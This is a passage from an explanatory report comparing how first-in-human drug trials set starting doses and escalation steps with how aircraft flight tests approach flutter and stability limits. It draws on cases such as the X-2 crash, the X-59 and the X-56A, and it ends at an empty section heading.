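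For well-known types of antibody, trials can start at a higher dose if the target concentration comes from the blood of patients taking a closely related antibody rather than from cell tests. The recommended dose of the cancer drug pembrolizumab is 200 mg every three weeks. Saber's model gives a first dose of about 0.26 mg using cell tests and 163 mg using patient data. Dividing the higher figure by 10 for safety leaves 16 mg, which is much closer to a useful dose. Saber could not find enough closely related CD3 drugs to use this method for them, although they have the narrowest margins.

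Small-molecule cancer drugs are less of a problem. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection*, by an industry group, found that a first dose based on the NOAEL, the highest dose with no observed adverse effects in animals, would have been safe in 82% of the cases examined. In the other 12, it would have exceeded the maximum tolerated or recommended dose, although staff could have monitored the toxicity in all but one.

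EMA partly accepts the criticism, saying that a first dose far below the one expected to work may not be appropriate for some patients, depending on how severe their disease is. For powerful immune-stimulating drugs, *Immunocytokines in cancer* still recommends MABEL as the main method, with animal data and more detailed modelling to make up for its caution. Relying mainly on MABEL seems right for drugs that bind CD3, but Saber's figures make it hard to defend for a new antibody in a class that doctors already know well.

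### What FDA still asks of animals

In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirement for antibodies and use computer models, human cells and small laboratory-grown organs instead. It aimed to start a pilot programme within about a year that would let selected developers rely mainly on non-animal tests.

FDA has since reduced the animal testing it asks for, mostly through drafts. In December 2025 it published *Monoclonal Antibodies*, a draft guidance on antibodies with a single target. The draft would let developers shorten six-month monkey studies to three months or omit them (Hayes, 2025, *FDA guidance would cut back on using monkeys for safety testing*). It excludes antibodies with several targets, such as ERY974. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026 (GaBI Online, 2026, *FDA Monoclonal Antibody Testing Guidance faces industry scrutiny*). In May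 2026, FDA proposed similar reductions for biological cancer drugs, including testing in one relevant species instead of two in some cases.

On 21 September 2026, FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations, so that they no longer imply that only animals can provide the evidence for a first trial. The rule does not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. It takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless significant objections lead FDA to withdraw it, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). The rule matters more for the first dose than the long monkey studies, which have little influence on it. Once the rule takes effect, a developer who wants to set the first dose from human cells can cite the regulations, but will still have to persuade FDA that those cells are a good guide for that drug.

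### Testing an aircraft on the ground

Engineers begin with a mathematical model that combines the mass and stiffness of the aircraft's parts with the forces the air exerts on them as they move. They use it to calculate the aircraft's natural patterns of vibration, such as the wings bending or twisting, and how the damping of each pattern changes with speed. This lets them predict the speed at which flutter would begin.

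The FAA describes a common way to judge the results for an airliner, using two tests. In the first, engineers leave the structure's own damping out of the calculation, and the air must not make any important vibration grow at speeds up to the design dive speed, the highest speed in the design. The second test extends to 15% above that speed, the margin that the US rule 14 CFR 25.629 requires. In this test the air may add energy to a vibration, but no faster than a modest amount of structural damping can remove it. That much damping would make each swing in still air about 9% smaller than the last. If the design dive speed is 400 knots, the first test applies up to 400 knots and the second up to 460. Test pilots don't have to fly at 460 knots, so the evidence for the margin comes from calculation and wind tunnels. In the 1940s, the US rules required a margin of 20%.

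The engineers then check the model against the real aircraft in a ground vibration test. They rest the aircraft on soft supports that let it move almost as if it were in the air, and shake it at a range of frequencies. Sensors all over the structure record the frequency, shape and damping of each vibration. If the measurements differ from the model, the engineers correct the model or use the measured vibrations directly in the flutter calculation, which the FAA also allows.

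Where engineers can't fully trust the calculated air forces, they may also test a small model in a wind tunnel. The model must match the aircraft's shape, and its mass and stiffness must be in the right proportions for it to vibrate in the same way. The FAA mentions T-shaped tails as a case that may need this extra check. Wind tunnels are also useful for studying failures that would be impractical to test in flight, such as a broken engine mount.

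Load tests check whether the aircraft is strong enough. The limit load is the largest load the designers expect in service. US rules require an airliner's structure to carry it without harmful permanent bending, and to carry 1.5 times as much for three seconds without breaking. Manufacturers usually run these tests on an airframe that will never fly. On the aircraft that will fly, engineers apply smaller, known loads and record the readings from strain gauges, which measure how much the metal stretches. They can then use the gauges to work out the loads in flight. Even so, Hashii and Thompson write that final structural clearance usually comes only after engineers compare the flight results with the structural analysis.

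Engineers use these results to set limits for the first flight, but they don't apply a fixed divisor like the factor of 10 for drugs. They vary the uncertain inputs, such as stiffness, fuel and wear, and see how far the predicted flutter speed falls. Suppose the best estimate is 520 knots and the least favourable combination lowers it to 470 knots. A first flight limited to 250 knots would reach 28% of the dynamic pressure at 470 knots. Engineers use the strength calculations and load tests to limit the load factor in a similar way.

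Unlike a drug trial, a flight test can't start at a tiny fraction of the operating range. If an aircraft needs 130 knots to stay in the air and its design dive speed is 400 knots, its lowest flying speed already produces 11% of the maximum dynamic pressure. Engineers can't make up for a poor prediction by starting a thousand times lower, so they have to get it roughly right before take-off.

### Correcting the prediction

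Engineers can meet this demand because they can correct their model by measuring the aircraft that is going to fly. Suppose the model predicts that the wing will twist back and forth 10 times per second and the ground test shows 9. Stiffness is proportional to the square of the frequency, so if the model has the right mass for the wing, the wing is about 19% less stiff in twisting than they assumed. They can correct the stiffness in the model and recalculate the flutter speed before anyone takes off.

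Testing more rats would make the NOAEL for rats more precise, but it would not show whether people are twice or a thousand times as sensitive. Human cells come from the right species, but cells in a dish can't reproduce all the ways organs affect one another. According to National Law Review, the FDA gives this as a reason animal studies may remain important. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about human sensitivity by comparing human and animal cells, or by using results from patients on a related drug. But when a drug has no close relatives, researchers can't measure how a whole human body responds to it until they give someone the first dose.

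Engineers also cannot check part of the aircraft model until the first flights. A ground vibration test takes place in still air, so it can confirm the wing's mass and stiffness but not the forces that fast-moving air will exert on it. Engineers estimate these forces from theory, wind tunnel tests and experience with similar aircraft until they can measure the damping in flight.

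## How large each step should be

A large step can skip the level at which a warning sign would have appeared, while smaller steps require more flights or cohorts. Teams usually compromise by taking large steps while the predicted danger is far away and smaller ones as it gets closer.

### Dives towards the limit

Many aircraft don't have enough engine power to reach their design dive speed in level flight, so the pilot climbs and then dives to gain the extra speed. In a series of build-up dives, the pilot goes a little faster each time, and engineers study the measurements before the next dive.

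Take the earlier example of an aircraft with a predicted flutter speed of 520 knots, or 470 on the least favourable assumptions. It has flown at up to 250 knots equivalent airspeed and has to reach 400. One simple rule makes each increase a fifth of the remaining distance to 470:

| Dive | Speed reached | Increase | Dynamic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already flown | 250 knots | | 10.1 kPa |
| 1 | 294 knots | 44 knots | 14.0 kPa |
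| 2 | 329 knots | 35 knots | 17.6 kPa |
| 3 | 357 knots | 28 knots | 20.7 kPa |
| 4 | 380 knots | 23 knots | 23.4 kPa |
| 5 | 398 knots | 18 knots | 25.7 kPa |

Five equal steps of 30 knots would cover about the same range, but the increase in dynamic pressure per step would grow from 2.6 kPa in the first dive to 3.7 kPa in the last, as the aircraft approached the predicted boundary.

The risk also rises because the prediction may be wrong. Suppose the engineers' uncertainty about the flutter speed follows a bell curve centred on 520 knots, with a standard deviation of 50. The chance that flutter begins between 250 and 357 knots is then about 1 in 1,800. The chance that it begins between 380 and 400 is about 1 in 180, so flutter is about ten times as likely to begin in the last 20 knots as in the first 107.

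A step in airspeed is useful only if it is larger than the pilot's likely error. In a 10-degree dive, gravity can add about 3.3 knots every second. A pilot who pulls out two seconds late may overshoot the target speed by nearly 7 knots, so steps of 5 knots would be too small.

### Apt's flight in the X-2

The Bell X-2 was a rocket aircraft that the US Air Force flew in the 1950s to explore speeds of up to Mach 3. A bomber released it in midair, and when the fuel ran out, the pilot glided to a dry lakebed at Edwards. Frank Everest, the main Air Force pilot, raised its speed over successive flights from Mach 1.4 to Mach 2.87 (Merlin, *Starbuster*, 2011).

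Stability measurements had not kept up with the aircraft's speed. To measure stability, engineers asked pilots to make short, sharp control movements and looked at how the aircraft responded. No pilot had done this above Mach 2.4, so for higher speeds the engineers had only wind tunnel results and theory. Stability at Mach 2.4 was already dangerously low, and they expected it to keep falling as speed increased.

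They had also built a simulator, one of the first used to plan test flights. When a pilot tried to bank at a simulated Mach 3, the wings stayed level or rolled the wrong way, and the aircraft then went violently out of control. The danger was greatest at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and a turn requires a higher angle because the wing has to produce more lift. The engineers therefore told pilots to fly nearly straight until they had slowed to Mach 2.4. On his fastest flight, Everest slowed to Mach 2.2 before he turned.

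Milburn Apt was an experienced test pilot, but This Day in Aviation's *27 September 1956* notes that he had never flown a rocket aircraft. He prepared with several hours in the simulator, briefings from the stability experts, ground runs of the engine and practice unpowered landings in a jet. According to Merlin, the Air Force first limited him to Mach 2.45, because the best flight path was difficult to fly on a first attempt. It later told him instead to stay within the speeds already flown and concentrate on improving the flight path. These instructions were hard to reconcile, since a better path would make the aircraft go faster.

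On 27 September 1956, the bomber released Apt at 31,800 feet. He climbed to 72,200 feet and went into a shallow dive. Everest had struggled with the flight path over eight flights, but Apt flew it almost perfectly. The engine also burned longer than planned, by 12.5 seconds according to This Day in Aviation and 15 in another account. The X-2 reached Mach 3.196, and Apt became the first person to fly faster than three times the speed of sound.

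The long burn had carried the pilot farther from the lakebed than he expected, and slowing to Mach 2.4 before turning would have taken him farther still. He began a left turn while still above Mach 3. Merlin thinks the pilot may have worried about getting back to Edwards. Pilots also tended to distrust the new simulator, which may have made its warning easier to ignore.

As the angle of attack rose to about 5 degrees, the aircraft lost much of its remaining stability. Apt used the ailerons, the control surfaces that roll an aircraft, to stop the left bank from increasing. But the ailerons also swung the nose sideways, and the air then striking the aircraft at an angle rolled it left more strongly than the ailerons could roll it right. The motion built slowly for about 17 seconds. Then, within about a second, the X-2 tumbled about all three axes and went into a spin. Apt separated the nose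 section, which served as an escape capsule, but its small parachute could only steady it, so he needed to climb out and use his own. The violent motion knocked him unconscious. He regained consciousness too late to bail out and died when the capsule hit the ground.

Apt's flight combined several steps that a cautious plan would have separated. He was new to rocket aircraft, and he flew 0.33 Mach faster than anyone had flown the X-2 and 0.8 Mach beyond the last stability measurements. The aircraft remained stable at Mach 3.2 while its angle of attack was low, but he then turned at that speed. A more gradual programme would have had him repeat one of Everest's slower flights first. Pilots would have made test control movements at, say, Mach 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0 before anyone attempted a turn at such speeds.

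Smaller steps would have given the engineers more measurements, but they already had a warning from Apt's practice runs in the simulator. When they developed the film from the flight recorders, the traces looked just like the ones from those runs.

### The X-59

NASA's X-59 is a current example of a slower build-up. Lockheed Martin built it to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a boom, and it is meant to cruise at Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. It first flew on 28 October 2025, at 230 mph and 12,000 feet. Flights resumed in March 2026 after maintenance, and NASA (2026) reported that the eighth and ninth flights, on 10 and 14 April, reached 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95.

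The team then kept the aircraft below the speed of sound for about seven weeks. It flew twice on 30 April, at altitudes from 12,000 to 43,000 feet. It also tested how the aircraft behaved at lower altitudes and speeds, and reviewed its progress in late May. The first supersonic flight followed on 5 June. In its announcement, NASA gave Mach 1.4 as the next step, and Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that the aircraft reached that speed a week later.

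| Date | Highest speed | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | about Mach 0.3 | 12,000 ft |
| 10 and 14 April 2026 | Mach 0.95 | 43,000 ft |
| 5 June 2026 | Mach 1.1 | 43,400 ft |
| 12 June 2026 | Mach 1.4 | 55,000 ft |
| 22 to 25 September 2026 | Mach 1.53 | above 56,000 ft |
| Planned maximum | Mach 1.6 | 60,000 ft |

The September figures come from El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026), which does not say whether the aircraft reached its top speed and altitude on the same flight. These are also only highlights, with many test points between them.

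The air loads probably fell slightly despite the seemingly large jump from Mach 1.1 to Mach 1.4, because the aircraft also climbed by more than 11,000 feet into thinner air. In a standard atmosphere, dynamic pressure would have been about 13.5 kPa on 5 June and 12.5 kPa on 12 June. The aircraft was also moving away from the speed of sound, where flutter is hardest to predict. Above Mach 1.4, the published increases in speed became smaller again.

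NASA reports no unexpected instability or excessive vibration in the X-59. Much of the work since June has covered the rest of the flight envelope, including low altitudes and speeds. NASA took over the aircraft from Lockheed Martin in November 2026. Ryan (2026), in *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, reports that the company will continue to support the tests as the programme moves towards measuring the aircraft's sound.

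### Multiplying the dose

Drug researchers usually think of a step as a multiple of the last dose, so going from 1 to 2 mg is as large a step as going from 100 to 200 mg. The plan for the TGN1412 trial, for example, was to raise the dose fivefold, then fourfold, then two and a half times.

Multiples make sense for a drug that acts through a receptor. If exposure is proportional to dose and occupancy is C/(C + Kd), then multiplying the dose by f can raise the occupancy by at most

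(√f − 1)/(√f + 1)

The change is largest when the step is centred on Kd, going from Kd/√f to Kd × √f. For a doubling (f = 2), this maximum is 17 percentage points. Researchers can use this limit without knowing Kd.

The limit is less reassuring if the effect rises more steeply than occupancy. With the steep curve C³/(C³ + EC₅₀³), f³ replaces f in the formula:

| Dose multiplied by | Largest change in occupancy | Largest change on the steep curve |
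|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 6 points | 17 points |
| 2 | 17 points | 48 points |
| 3 | 27 points | 68 points |
| 10 | 52 points | 94 points |

A team that accepts changes of up to 17 points could therefore double the dose on the ordinary curve, but raise it by only 26% on the steep one. This is why the European Medicines Agency ties the size of each increase to the steepness of the dose-response curve. The agency also wants the protocol to give the maximum number of cohorts and, for each planned dose, the estimated exposure and any adverse effects expected. To depart from its planned steps, a team must submit a formal amendment unless the protocol already contains rules for the change.

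A low starting dose can lead to larger steps. A trial with six cohorts has five increases, so each has to be about 2.5-fold if the highest dose is 100 times the first, or about fourfold if it is 1,000 times the first. Researchers who start very low and keep the usual number of cohorts therefore move some of the risk from the first dose to the later steps. Covering the 1,000-fold range by doubling would take 11 cohorts.

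In the modified Fibonacci scheme for cancer trials, the dose typically rises by 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33%. A drug that starts at 1 mg goes to 2, 3.3, 5, 7 and 9.3 mg. If the first dose was equivalent to a tenth of the dose that killed 10% of animals, the sixth is equivalent to nearly that full dose. Doubling the first dose five times would have reached more than three times that level.

However, the scheme uses no information about the particular drug. After the TGN1412 trial, the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommended that every protocol justify its dose steps. It also recommended estimating in advance how many adverse reactions to expect at each dose, so that a trial team could compare its results with those estimates.

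### What a clean cohort proves

A few people without side effects are weak evidence that a dose is safe. If a dose harms a proportion p of people, the chance that n participants all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least one time in 20 is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no participant has a reaction, the upper limit on the true reaction rate, at 95% confidence, is 63% after three participants and 39% after six. The researchers would need 29 participants without a reaction to bring that limit below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

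Several cohorts without reactions give more evidence than one, but mostly about the lowest dose. Suppose five cohorts, each with six people on the drug, have no reactions. If risk never falls as the dose rises, all 30 people count as evidence about the first dose, because they received at least that much. The upper limit on the risk of a reaction is then about 10% for the first dose. For the fifth dose, from which the team will take its next step, it is still 39%.

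In a cohort of eight, researchers often give the drug to six people and a placebo to two. The Royal Statistical Society points out that an unequal split makes it harder for the people monitoring safety to judge how well participants tolerate a dose before the next increase. For a measurement such as heart rate, the variance of the estimated difference between the groups is a third larger with a 6–2 split than with 4–4. But giving the drug to six people rather than four raises the chance of seeing a reaction that affects 1 in 20 people from 19% to 26%.

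Researchers can learn more from a cohort if they look at everyone's measurements as well as counting the people who have reactions. A steady rise in heart rate across six volunteers may be informative even if they all feel well.

### The 3+3 rule

Cancer trials often accept some serious side effects, so they need a rule for how many are too many. Under the 3+3 rule, researchers raise the dose if none of three patients has a dose-limiting side effect. If one does, they give three more patients the same dose and raise it only if none of those three has such a side effect. If two or more of the three or six patients are affected, researchers stop raising the dose and usually recommend the next lower one.

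If the true rate at a dose is p, the chance that all of the first three escape is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one is affected is 3p(1 − p)², and the next three must then all escape. The chance of going up is therefore

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| True rate of dose-limiting side effects | Chance of going up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

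A dose that seriously harms half of all patients passes about one time in six. But the rule more often stops escalation too early. Suppose five doses have true rates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%, and the researchers want the one with 30%. They will recommend it only if the first four doses pass and the fifth fails, which happens in just 26% of trials. In 69%, escalation stops earlier and they recommend a lower dose.

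The main reason is that the 3+3 rule ends the escalation when two patients out of six are affected, even though this is the most likely result when the true rate is 30%. The rule also doesn't use the results from lower doses.

### Designs that use a model

The continual reassessment method, introduced in 1990, uses the results from all doses to choose the next one. Researchers set a target toxicity rate and choose a family of curves that relate dose to toxicity. After each cohort, they calculate which curves fit the results best and give the next patients the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

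A small invented example uses three curves, which the researchers consider equally likely at first:

| Patients are | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Average | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Tolerant | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Three patients at dose 2 have no dose-limiting side effects, and then one of three at dose 3 does. Multiplying the probabilities of these results under each curve gives a 32% chance that patients are sensitive, 39% that they are average and 29% that they are tolerant. The weighted average rate of dose-limiting side effects is 20% at dose 3 and 33% at dose 4. The method chooses dose 4 because its rate is closer to the 30% target.

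Many doctors would hesitate to raise the dose after one serious reaction in three patients. Escalation with overdose control adds a limit, often 25%, on the chance that the next dose's rate of serious reactions exceeds the target. Here dose 4 exceeds the target if patients are sensitive, which has a 32% chance of being true, so the next patients stay at dose 3. The 3+3 rule would also keep them there, but without using the result from dose 2.

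The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, needs no calculation during the trial because researchers can print its decisions as a table beforehand. In the standard version, if the target is for 30% of patients to have a dose-limiting side effect, researchers raise the dose when at most 23.6% of patients at the current dose have had one and lower it when at least 35.9% have. In between, they treat more patients at the same dose.

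For the first six patients at a dose, treated in groups of three, BOIN and 3+3 raise the dose after the same results. If two of the six are affected (33%), BOIN stays at the dose, while 3+3 abandons it. When the true rate is 30%, 3+3 abandons the dose 51% of the time, while BOIN moves down 31% of the time and can return later. The drawback is that when the true rate is 50%, in 14% of cases BOIN keeps treating patients at that dose after the first six, whereas 3+3 would have stopped.

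In simulated trials, statisticians have generally found that model-based designs select the intended dose more often than 3+3 does. These results depend on the toxicity curves simulated and on how many patients each design may use. Six people provide little certainty under any design, but a design that uses all the earlier results discards less of the evidence.

### The cost of small steps

Once a step fits within the gap between the warning and the harm, making it smaller usually adds little safety. Smaller steps also require more flights, and every flight has risks unrelated to the increase in speed. An explosion destroyed one of the two X-2s during a test while it was still attached to its carrier aircraft, before it had ever flown under power.

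More flights also take time. NASA saved time with the X-59 by flying more often, up to six times in one week. This works only if the engineers can analyse each flight before the next one. Drug trials are harder to speed up because some effects take days to appear. The European Medicines Agency says that researchers should not compromise safety to get data faster, but also that they should not expose more people than they need to.

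In a cancer trial, smaller steps mean that more patients get doses too low to help them. Suppose the first dose is 6,000 times lower than one that might work. If the dose doubles each time, it takes 13 increases to reach that level, and with three patients per dose, 39 patients get less than that. If the first eight doses go to one patient each, as in the early cohorts of the cibisatamab trial, the number falls to 23. Tripling the dose with three patients each time gives a similar number, 24, but the steps are larger near the dose that might work. It therefore seems better to use fewer patients at the lowest doses, where the predicted risk is low, and keep the smaller steps and larger cohorts for the doses that might help or harm.

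The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged a similar shift through Project Optimus, a programme on cancer drug doses that began in 2021. Researchers had often taken the highest tolerable dose into later trials. This suited older chemotherapy, which usually worked better at higher doses, but once a drug has saturated its target, a higher dose may only cause more side effects. In guidance from 2024, the agency recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them.

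These comparisons need far more patients than a dose escalation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a dose that shrinks tumours in 40% of patients and one that shrinks them in 30%, researchers would need about 356 patients on each dose. With a few dozen on each, they can often measure differences in exposure and common side effects, but will probably miss a modest loss of benefit.

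## Reading the approach of flutter between test points

Flight testers can often tell that flutter is near because the structure takes longer and longer to recover from a small disturbance. At each test point they shake the aircraft, measure how quickly the vibration dies away, and use the result to estimate how much faster the aircraft can safely fly.

### How flutter begins

A wing can bend, which moves its tip up and down, and it can twist, which raises its front edge relative to its rear edge. Each motion has its own natural frequency. On the ground, engineers measured about 14 cycles per second (Hz) for bending and 22 Hz for twisting on the small test wing that NASA flew attached to an F-15.

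In flight, the wing's bending and twisting affect each other through the air. When the wing twists nose-up, it meets the air at a steeper angle and produces more lift. This extra lift adds energy to the bending if the wing is moving up and removes energy if it is moving down. As long as the frequencies of the two motions are far apart, the twisting drifts in and out of step with the bending, and the energy added and removed mostly cancels out.

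The air also acts like extra springs, which usually draw the two frequencies together as dynamic pressure rises. Once they are close enough, bending and twisting can combine into a single vibration in which the wing is nose-up as it rises and nose-down as it falls, so the air adds energy in every cycle. Flutter begins at the speed where this energy equals the energy that damping removes.

Engineers often express damping as a ratio, ζ. When damping is light, each swing is e^(−2πζ) times the size of the last. At a ratio of 0.04, each swing is 22% smaller than the last, and at zero, all the swings stay the same size. If the ratio falls to −0.01, each swing is 6% larger than the last, and a 15 Hz vibration grows more than sixfold in two seconds.

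### One test point

In the early years of aviation, pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable. Kehoe dates the first formal flutter test to 1935, when Von Schlippe in Germany shook an aircraft with a rotating off-centre weight and plotted the size of the vibration against airspeed. The same shaking produces a larger vibration as damping falls, so a steep rise in the plot was a warning of flutter. Engineers now use better equipment, but they still shake the structure and analyse its recorded response for signs of instability.

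*Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes one test point for the small wing. The pilot first held the F-15 straight and level for 30 seconds at Mach 0.60 and 20,000 feet, while sensors recorded the effect of turbulence. Six patches on the wing, made of a material that changes shape under voltage, then shook it for 60 seconds at frequencies rising from 5 to 35 Hz. The sensor readings went by radio to the control room.

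Noise hid the bending vibration in the raw recording, so the engineers filtered and averaged the data and calculated how strongly the wing responded at each frequency. In a plot of this response, a vibration appears as a peak, which is taller and narrower when damping is lower. The engineers fitted a mathematical model to the response and found a bending frequency of 16.5 Hz and a twisting frequency of 22.6 Hz. The two were about 6 Hz apart, compared with 8 Hz on the ground, but both vibrations still had plenty of damping. After a knock, each swing would have been roughly 30% smaller than the last.

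Engineers can also knock the structure and measure the resulting vibration directly. If successive peaks are 10, 7.8 and 6.1 units high, the damping ratio is ln(10/7.8)/(2π), or about 0.04.

They then compare the frequencies and damping with their predictions before the control room clears the next point. If the response is too weak or noisy to analyse, the pilot repeats the test point. At Mach 0.80 the flight corridor was too short for a full sweep, so the team accepted the first 45 seconds. By then a steady sweep has reached 27.5 Hz, above both frequencies that mattered.

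### Predicting the flutter speed

The most common way to predict flutter is to fit a curve to the damping measured at several speeds and extend it to the speed where damping reaches zero. *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements* (Kim, 2026) reports that manufacturers still typically do this to certify an aircraft. The extrapolation is difficult because damping can stay nearly constant, or even rise, until the aircraft is close to flutter.

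In 1964, Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a flutter margin that combines damping with frequency. Suppose the two vibrations have frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, in radians per second, and die away in proportion to e^(−β₁t) and e^(−β₂t). Let D be half the difference between the squared frequencies, (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2, let S be half their sum, and let b be the average of β₁ and β₂. The flutter margin is then

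F = [D + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂(S + 2b²) − [D(β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁) + 2b²]²

F is positive while both vibrations die away. Flutter begins when β₁ falls to zero. The middle term then disappears and the two square brackets become equal, so F is zero. If both vibrations have the same light damping, F is close to D², so it falls as the frequencies converge even if the damping stays the same.

F also falls more smoothly than damping because it depends directly on the coefficients of the equation whose solutions give the frequencies and decay rates. These coefficients change gradually with dynamic pressure, but the solutions can change much more suddenly, just as √x changes quickly near zero even when x changes at a steady rate. Under the method's assumptions, F is a quadratic function of dynamic pressure.

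A hypothetical wing shows the difference in an extreme form. Its natural frequencies are 14 and 22 Hz, the air adds no damping, and flutter begins at 400 knots equivalent airspeed.

| Speed | Bending | Twisting | Time for vibrations to halve | F, compared with its value at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 14.2 Hz | 21.9 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 94% |
| 300 knots | 14.9 Hz | 21.4 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 68% |
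| 350 knots | 15.7 Hz | 20.8 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 41% |
| 380 knots | 16.7 Hz | 20.0 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 19% |
| 390 knots | 17.2 Hz | 19.6 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 10% |
| 400 knots | 18.4 Hz | 18.4 Hz | One never halves | 0% |

Damping falls only in the last knot before flutter, so engineers who extended the damping curve from 390 knots would predict that this wing never flutters. If they fitted a quadratic to F at 200, 300 and 350 knots, they would predict flutter at exactly 400 knots. Predictions for real wings are less exact, because the measurements contain errors and more than two vibrations may be involved.

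The flutterometer, a computer program that NASA tested on the small wing, compares the response measured in flight with that of a mathematical model and increases the errors allowed in the model until they can explain the difference. It then calculates the lowest speed at which flutter could occur with errors up to that size. At the Mach 0.60 test point, Lind needed to allow a 4% error in stiffness, 2% in the air forces and much larger errors in damping and the sensor readings, which affect the flutter speed less. Allowing for these errors lowered the predicted flutter speed from 445 knots to 405 knots in the worst case. A similar calculation for an F/A-18 fighter, in *Improved Flight Test Procedures for Flutter Clearance*, suggested that flutter might begin closer to the flight envelope than engineers had thought.

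### The Aerostructures Test Wing

These methods are hard to check on ordinary aircraft because a successful test programme stops before flutter. NASA could let the small wing on the F-15, called the Aerostructures Test Wing, reach flutter. The wing weighed 2.66 pounds and was mostly foam, fibreglass and carbon fibre, with no large metal parts that might hit the fighter if the wing broke. A boom at the wingtip contained tungsten powder. For the first flight, in March 2001, the team distributed the weight so that flutter would begin far above the test speeds. They then changed the distribution for the four flights in April.

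Lind compared five prediction methods on the data from April. Besides extrapolated damping, the flutter margin and the flutterometer, he tried a measure of how quickly the whole response died away and a method that needed only turbulence to shake the wing. He gives the predictions as true airspeeds. Converted to equivalent airspeed with a standard atmosphere and rounded to the nearest 5 knots, they are:

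| Method | Mach 0.70 | Mach 0.75 | Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated damping | 460 | No valid result | 495 |
| Flutter margin | No valid result | 515 | 460 |
| Decay of the whole response | No valid result | 495 | 500 |
| Turbulence method | 375 | 405 | 505 |
| Flutterometer | 465 | 445 | 415 |
| Best estimate of true flutter speed | 495 | 480 | 465 |

At Mach 0.80 the five predictions differed by only 4% in true airspeed, but they ranged from 415 to 505 knots in equivalent airspeed. The flutter margin method was nearly exact, while extrapolating the damping gave a speed about 30 knots too high, which is dangerous because flutter would begin before the predicted speed. At Mach 0.65 only the flutterometer produced a usable prediction. The turbulence method's prediction was nearly four times the true speed, and the other three methods gave no valid speed.

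In Lind's pooled analysis, the four methods that relied only on flight data gave widely scattered predictions or none from test points below 350 knots, because damping in the bending vibration showed no clear downward trend until between 350 and 375 knots. At 375 knots, the wing was already at two-thirds of the dynamic pressure at which it would flutter. As the wing flew faster, the predictions from all four methods approached the actual flutter speed of 460 knots, and extrapolated damping and the flutter margin were particularly accurate. The flutterometer predicted about 405 knots almost from the start and did not improve.

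These results support using the flutterometer at low speed and flight data near the boundary, as Lind recommends. They are weaker evidence that the flutterometer is always cautious. Its underlying model already predicted too low a flutter speed, so allowing for errors could only lower the prediction further. Lind wanted to repeat the test with an accurate model. A model that seriously overestimated the flutter speed, or omitted an important vibration, would be a harder test.

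*A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer*, by Lind, Voracek and colleagues, describes the last flight, when the engineers knew that flutter was close and were trying to find the exact speed at which it would begin. The pilot had finished the test point at Mach 0.825 and was accelerating by about 0.01 Mach per second towards the next one when flutter began at about Mach 0.83. It destroyed the wing within about two seconds, breaking off the boom and roughly the outer fifth of the wing. The control room told the pilot to abort, but the call took about as long to say as the wing took to break. The F-15 was unharmed.

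The team had hoped to save the wing. They had a correct warning and were increasing speed slowly, but once flutter started, people could not react in time. The crew of a new airliner has no reason to search for the exact flutter speed this way, because its engineers only need to show that the flutter speed lies beyond the required margin.

### Flying past flutter in the X-56A

The X-56A was a remotely piloted, tailless aircraft with a 28-foot wingspan and very flexible wings. NASA used it to test whether a computer could suppress flutter by moving the control surfaces. If this works reliably, designers could use longer, lighter wings that save fuel. Lockheed Martin built two of the aircraft and lost one on its first take-off with the flexible wings.

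In the X-56A, flutter combined wing bending with pitching of the whole aircraft, rather than with wing twisting. Schaefer, Suh and colleagues (2023) report in *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* that the pitching frequency rose with speed and approached the bending frequency at about 100 knots. The damping of one vibration then began to fall.

The team raised the speed by 10 knots at a time until it was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, and then by 5. At each new speed, the outer control surfaces moved 1 to 1.5 degrees for a quarter of a second to start a vibration. The engineers continued only if the damping ratio was above 0.04 with the control system working. The pilot then tried small climbs and turns, and the engineers checked that the control system itself was not close to becoming unstable.

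A good damping ratio at this stage showed only that the computer had the vibration under control. To find out how close the aircraft itself was to flutter, the engineers moved the control surfaces in known patterns and calculated the frequencies and damping the aircraft would have without the computer. They used these to calculate the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin. The first predictions of the flutter speed were far off, but at 10 knots below that speed, the prediction was accurate to within 1 knot.

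Over 31 flights, NASA raised the aircraft's speed from 60 to 120 knots. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and 114 knots with a lot, so the aircraft flew 5 to 8% above its flutter speed.

The team also checked the flutter speed directly. The computer started a vibration, froze all the control surfaces, at first for one cycle and later for three or four, and then took control again. This gave the X-56A a way to recover that the Aerostructures Test Wing did not have. Below the flutter speed, the vibration shrank while the surfaces were frozen. About 2 knots above it, the third swing came close to the test limits, and the team stopped increasing the speed for these tests.

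### When the warning fails

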